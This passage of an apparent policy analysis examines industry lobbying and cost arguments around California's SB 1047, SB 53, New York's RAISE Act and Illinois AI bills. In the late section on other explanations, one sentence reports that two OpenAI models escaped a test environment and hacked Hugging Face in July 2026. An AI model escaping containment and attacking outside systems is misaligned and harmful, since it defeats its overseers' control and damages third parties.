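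Wiener told founders at a Y Combinator event that people in technology had predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law and that it "did not happen", CalMatters reported. That is a reason not to take such predictions at face value, but it is not conclusive, because a privacy law does not expose a company to damages for a mass-casualty attack.

### Prison, proof of safety and open source

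Some claims in the letters and the wider campaign drew accusations of dishonesty. Whether an accusation was fair often depends on when the claim was made, so the table lists a verdict for each of three versions of the bill.

| Claim | 30 April draft | 3 July draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive could go to prison for lying in a certification | True | True | False |
| A developer could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | False | False | False |
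| A developer had to prove that its model was harmless | Partly true, for an exemption | False | False |
| A developer had to be able to shut down copies run by others | True | Arguable | False |
| The bill banned open-weight models | False | False | False |
| The bill could deter some open-weight releases | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

The claim that developers could go to prison caused the most anger. Y Combinator wrote that a perjury penalty meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Wiener called this "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires a knowing lie, so a wrong prediction about a model would not be a crime.

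The July draft required a senior executive to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. The certification also had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, so parts of it were forecasts.

Wiener was right about what Y Combinator had written, because an executive who honestly judged an attack unlikely would not have lied if it happened anyway. But Wiener went too far when he added that the criminal exposure "simply does not exist in the bill", since his next sentence described a crime the bill would have created, intentionally lying to the government.

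Andreessen Horowitz made more careful claims. In its interview with Midha, the firm said that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new agency could lead to jail, which was true if the misrepresentation was deliberate. In its August letter, the firm argued that executives would have to make difficult judgments about which risks to include, and might face charges if they left out some remote disaster. But it also explained that perjury requires knowledge of the facts in question, which would protect most executives who made an honest judgment.

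Andreessen Horowitz also got the timing wrong, suggesting that developers would have to swear to a product's risks before selling it. The July draft required the first certification within 30 days after release, and yearly ones while the model was in use.

The firm's best argument against the perjury clause was that an executive facing even a small risk of prosecution would want legal advice, and the lawyers would probably recommend listing every conceivable danger. The company would then pay for a longer document that was less useful to the state. That cost is real but modest for a company spending $100 million on computing. The August amendments removed the clause, and the California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged the change in its alert.

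The spring drafts exempted a developer from most duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. This test was demanding but required less than proof, and by 30 April a developer could choose not to claim the exemption. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, though the venture association was still quoting its wording in August. Lovely reports that Andreessen Horowitz accused the bill of making developers "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes, which somewhat overstates the test. Lovely's objection that the bill "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance is not quite right either, because it overlooks the spring drafts.

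Engine made a related mistake in August when it objected to certifying a model's safety before training. The July draft had moved certification to after release. The mistake was partly understandable, because the draft still required developers to write a protocol before training that would provide reasonable assurance if they followed it.

Lovely also criticises Lofgren and other members of Congress for writing that the bill forced companies to follow voluntary federal guidance. The July draft required developers only to "consider" such guidance, but in May SIIA and its allies had quoted a rule that developers "incorporate all applicable covered guidance" before claiming the exemption. So the members of Congress seem to have described an old draft.

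Y Combinator said the shutdown and testing rules could act as a "de facto ban" on open source, while Wiener insisted the bill did "nothing to stifle" open models. Both overstated their case. No draft banned open weights, but the developer's duties could have deterred some releases.

In an alert issued after the August amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce still made exaggerated claims about the bill. It compared an AI developer to an engine maker that is "automatically liable" for whatever someone builds with its engine. Under the August text, a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have breached its duty. The alert also quoted the bill as requiring cloud companies to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The coalition's May letter used the same word, but by July the bill's wording was "train".

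### How far letters reveal a financial stake

People write these letters to win votes, so they choose arguments that will persuade the reader. A senator worried about the budget will care more about lost tax revenue than about a venture fund's returns. If a letter doesn't mention a cost, that is therefore poor evidence that the writer didn't care about it.

Some of the letters also reuse other opponents' text. The venture association's August letter closely follows passages in the May coalition letter, which is probably why it criticized wording that was no longer in the bill. Its September letter repeats a sentence from the California Chamber of Commerce's alert almost word for word, warning that the bill "would only hamstring businesses" that could build protective technology. Such copying is normal in lobbying, but a repeated complaint is not evidence that each group worked out its losses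 separately.

The number of objections does not measure how much each one mattered. Andreessen Horowitz gave the open-source advisory committee its own heading, as it did perjury, although the committee was unlikely to cost anyone much. A company might list ten complaints when only one really worries it, because the other nine may win over a few more legislators.

Much of the lobbying also took place in private. OpenAI thanked Wiener for his staff's "engagement with us over the last several months", so they had talked well before the company sent its letter. It is unclear whether OpenAI discussed the penalty clause in those meetings, or in how much detail.

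Objections about uncertainty are the hardest to classify, because a vague provision can cost a company money even if a court later reads it in the company's favor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a duty would cost a developer $2 million a year on a narrow reading and $20 million on a broad one. A developer that can't risk a violation will prepare for the broad reading. If a court adopts the narrow reading a year later, the developer will have spent $18 million more than it needed to.

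Complaints about vagueness therefore can't automatically be treated as symbolic. But people can call almost any law vague, so it helps to check whether the writer identified the competing readings. Andreessen Horowitz did this for the shutdown duty, where the July draft could mean that a developer was responsible for every copy of a covered model or only for those it controlled. The California Chamber of Commerce came close when it asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if some risk of catastrophe remained. The venture association's September letter mentioned only "regulatory inconsistency and uncertainty", which doesn't indicate what its members would have had to spend.

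## Before-and-after evidence: whether opposition fell when the costs fell

The August 2024 amendments removed several costly provisions that opponents had attacked, which allows a rough test of whether cost drove the opposition. If it did, some opponents should have softened their positions. They had about six weeks to announce a change, because the Appropriations Committee approved the amendments on 15 August and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

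Comparing opposition before and after the amendments is a crude test, because the amendments also raised some costs, for example by bringing the audits forward, and they left damages uncapped. Lower costs also might not change a company's position. If a company expected the July draft to cost it $10 million a year and to bring it $1 million in benefits, it would still have opposed a version that cost $4 million. Continued opposition is therefore weak evidence that cost didn't matter, while a change of position is better evidence that it did.

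### Who changed position

| Organisation or person | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would not support the bill without extensive changes | Thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed, but acknowledged that the perjury clause had gone |
| SIIA | Opposed | Opposed |
| NVCA | Opposed | Opposed, without naming a costly provision |
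| AI Alliance and Mozilla | Critical | Still critical |
| OpenAI | No public letter | Opposed |
| Elon Musk | No known objection | Supported |

Only Anthropic clearly moved from objecting to the bill towards supporting it. Musk announced his support after the amendments, but nothing suggests they changed his mind.

The trade associations are a poor test of whether costs drove the opposition. Most of their members would never have trained a covered model, so the amendments saved them almost nothing. The amendments also did little to address their indirect worries, such as fewer open-weight models or lower valuations.

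OpenAI's opposition is harder to explain, because it came out against the bill just after amendments had lowered the cost to companies. It may already have objected in private, during its months of talks with Wiener's staff. The amendments also made the bill more likely to become law. Suppose, with invented figures, that they cut a company's cost under the bill from $10 million to $7 million but raised the chance of enactment from 30 to 60 percent. The expected cost would have risen from $3 million to $4.2 million, giving the company more reason to write a public letter against the bill.

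### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic's July letter is unusually useful because it set out the company's conditions for support in advance. Anthropic promised to support SB 1047 if the legislature made all the changes the company had proposed, and said it might or might not do so if the legislature made only some.

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the principle that large developers should have a safety plan, tell the truth about it and have a reason to make it work. It objected to the state deciding what a good plan contained. Under the July draft, the Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance that developers had to consider, and the attorney general could have sued over a weak plan before anyone was hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's plan, the Responsible Scaling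 Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It warned that a state agency with no experience of building such models could easily require the wrong things, and that the agency's demands might change with its "opinions or political agenda".

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would write its own plan, and the state could act before a catastrophe only if the company failed to write, publish or follow the plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If defects in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic thought this should also appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could skip precautions they considered pointless if they accepted the risk of liability.

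The legislature adopted some of these requests.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in the enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but the Government Operations Agency took over its main tasks |
| Narrow enforcement before harm | Partly granted: penalties narrowed, court orders still available for any violation |
| Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted |
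| Remove the perjury clause and the uniform price list | Granted |
| Let the state raise the compute threshold but not lower it | Refused |
| Stop courts from ordering the deletion of a model | Partly granted: the text no longer named deletion |
| Set a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted: a $10 million minimum alongside the compute threshold |
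| Remove customer checks by cluster operators | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Refused |

Anthropic told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill looked "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign. Anthropic was still worried about the audits. The Government Operations Agency's guidance to developers was not binding, but the agency could issue binding rules for the auditors who would judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It could therefore have influenced safety plans indirectly. Anthropic also called the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred "a vector for overreach".

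Anthropic asked the legislature to keep liability for damages after a catastrophe, potentially the largest sum in the bill, but wanted to remove supervision that might cost much less in any one year. This makes sense in terms of expected cost. Anthropic believed that tort law already made developers responsible for much of this harm. On that view, in the earlier example of a $5 billion harm, the bill added about $250,000 a year to a developer's expected liability. A dispute with a regulator that delayed a model earning $50 million a month by one month would cost $50 million, so even a 1 percent yearly chance of such a delay would have an expected cost of $500,000 a year.

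A developer can also reduce its liability for carelessness by being careful, but it can't do much about an agency that misunderstands its technology. Anthropic's request about deletion fits this too. It objected that deletion could destroy an asset that had taken "enormous time and resources to create", and proposed that developers keep a minimal number of copies under strict security. Anthropic seems to have feared losing control of its product to officials more than paying for a disaster it thought it could prevent.

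Anthropic had commercial reasons to prefer this version of the bill. It already had a safety plan, and it complained to Newsom that some competitors had none and others had vague ones. Requiring plans would therefore have cost those competitors more than Anthropic. Tying liability to the quality of the plan would also have favoured Anthropic, which thought its plan was among the best. The price list would have applied to Anthropic's own covered models, and a longer reporting deadline would have saved its staff trouble. The company's stated concern about catastrophes may still have been sincere, but readers can't separate it from these interests using the letters alone, because both were reasons to seek the same amendments.

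### Cheaper laws in California and New York

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer decides what the framework contains. Unlike SB 1047, it does not provide for damages, compulsory audits or a shutdown duty. Before passing the bill, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

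New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became less costly for developers in the same way. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Like SB 1047, it also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The agreed amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

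The table applies each scheme to a model that took $500 million of computing to train. The last column shows the total of the maximum penalties for a first violation and two later ones.

| Law | First violation | Each later violation | Three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled text | $50 million | $150 million | $350 million |
| SB 53, as signed in 2025 | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
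| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| RAISE Act, with the agreed amendments | $1 million | $3 million | $7 million |

A first violation could therefore have cost 50 times as much under SB 1047 as under either of the later laws. The gap in expected cost is smaller, because SB 53's penalty does not depend on harm. For example, a 10 percent annual chance of a $1 million penalty under SB 53 has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, the same as a 0.2 percent annual chance of SB 1047's $50 million penalty. The later laws also penalise fewer companies, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both have a $500 million revenue test.

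Opposition to SB 53 was weaker than opposition to SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 outright, saying that it relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had both opposed SB 1047, told the legislature that they would oppose SB 53 unless the bill was amended further, a softer position than asking for a veto. The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 without conditions. The committee that recorded these positions warned that some of them might not yet reflect amendments published a few days earlier, so opposition may have been weaker by the final vote.

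SB 53 also met several of Anthropic's July 2024 requests. It allows 15 days to report most incidents, lets companies write their own plans, penalises false statements and leaves contractors out of its whistleblower rules. But it omits the post-catastrophe liability that was central to Anthropic's proposal. When Anthropic listed the improvements it still wanted, it asked for more detail about testing and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, but did not mention liability. The company was evidently willing to accept liability in 2024, but its support for a law did not depend on liability being included.

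OpenAI moved more slowly. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom in August 2025 to exempt developers from California's rules if they complied with federal or international ones. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once opposed.

Both companies expressed support for the RAISE Act. Anthropic's support is surprising because the agreed version creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and charges them for it. It also gives them 72 hours to report most incidents, the deadline Anthropic called too short in 2024. Companies still write their own safety frameworks under the act, which probably mattered more to Anthropic than the new office or the deadline.

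Andreessen Horowitz took a harder line in New York. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the funders of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Hochul had not yet signed the act, and the text the legislature had passed still carried the higher penalties. The campaign therefore doesn't show how the firm would have responded if the version with lower penalties had been proposed from the start.

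### Audits and limits on liability in 2026

By 2026 some large developers were willing to accept outside audits. In July, Illinois became the first state to require them for large frontier developers (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). One audit was a small cost for either company at the $0.5 million to $2 million a year assumed earlier.

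California followed on 9 September with two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for the state to designate independent organisations that can assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out covered audits after that. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On this description, the laws regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

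OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because they would create separate rules for California while national and international standards were still being developed. Neither Xinhua nor StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions the civil immunity that an earlier version of SB 813 offered.

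OpenAI also backed a bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois bill, SB 3444, in February 2026. It was an initiative of OpenAI, according to Cutinello, a reporter covering the Illinois legislature. The bill used much of SB 1047's vocabulary for the opposite purpose. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), as the bill is titled, defines a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a model causes or materially enables. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

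A developer that qualified for protection would have been liable for such a harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could qualify by publishing a safety protocol, following it until the model's release, and publishing a report on the model's risks. It could also qualify by accepting certain European Union requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency that included access to its models for testing. The protection would have ended if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

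SB 3444 would have removed developers' liability for carelessness in the largest disasters but not in smaller ones. Read literally, the bill could have left a careless developer owing damages if its model killed 99 people but nothing if it killed 100. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Weil, the advocate of strict liability, who called this approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI defended it as a way to reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

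The bill stalled in the Senate, which sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, the day of its last deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, official bill record, 2026).

The earlier example of a $5 billion harm gives a rough value for this protection. Under strong existing law, the developer's expected cost without SB 1047 was $4 million a year. If nine in ten of these cases involved carelessness but not recklessness, SB 3444 would have saved the developer $3.6 million of that, about 14 times what SB 1047 would have added. Under weak existing law, SB 3444 would have saved $900,000, less than half of the $2 million that SB 1047 would have added. So for a developer that believed it was already exposed to lawsuits, the protection in Illinois was worth more than the new liability in California would have cost.

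OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is better evidence that it cared about damages than anything in its 2024 letter, which did not mention them. But by the time it supported the bill, lawsuits over its chatbot had given it a new reason to want protection. A company also risks little by asking for protection, apart from some harm to its reputation, so we cannot infer from the request how much OpenAI thought the protection was worth. Anthropic was more consistent, accepting liability for catastrophes in 2024 and opposing its removal two years later.

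### Other explanations for the pattern

Opposition fell much more after the large cost cuts in SB 53 than after the smaller cuts to SB 1047 in August 2024, as expected if cost drove the opposition. But the two bills also differed in ways unrelated to cost. SB 53 drew on the recommendations of Newsom's working group, and one of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a critic of SB 1047. Some opponents may have trusted this process more, or expected Newsom to sign the resulting bill.

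Some opponents may have objected to states regulating AI at all. That would explain why the August amendments didn't move OpenAI, since no change to the penalties could have met its objection. But OpenAI later supported state laws in New York, Illinois and California. It told Munis that it hoped such laws would inform a national framework, so it still preferred federal rules but no longer treated that preference as a reason to oppose every state bill. The states had also made compliance simpler by copying one another. New York and California use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and Crowell & Moring describes the three states' laws as essentially a national framework. Complying with several state laws costs less when the laws match, so OpenAI's shift on state regulation may still have been about cost.

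The Business Software Alliance is a better example of opposition on principle. It opposed California's audit laws for adding to a fragmented system, even though the laws' direct duties fell mostly on auditors. But its members may have expected to pay more for audits, so cost may also have been a reason for its opposition.

A company might also oppose a cheap law because it expects the legislature to make it more expensive later. If a law costs $2 million a year now but has a 20 percent chance of soon costing $20 million, the expected cost is $5.6 million. Cutting the current cost to $1 million would lower that only to $4.8 million. This fear had some basis. Less than a year after SB 53 became law, Illinois added compulsory audits. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies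 to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But the order responded to alarm over incidents involving AI systems, and California might have acted on those even if it had no law already.

Those incidents also changed OpenAI's position. In July 2026 two of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. California's reporting rules did not cover the incident. The next month OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Constantin says the proposal would require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. That would have raised OpenAI's own compliance costs, so falling costs cannot explain the request. The incident also cannot explain OpenAI's support for the New York and Illinois laws, which came earlier.

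Few opponents changed their position in August 2024, probably in part because they had already committed themselves publicly. They had spent months warning that SB 1047 would drive startups out of California or end open-source AI. An association that had told its members this could hardly announce two weeks later that a new standard of care and a shorter list of penalties had solved the problem. Anthropic could change its position more easily because it had published its conditions in July. It told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". The same amendments might have won over more companies in April, before most opponents had put their objections in writing.
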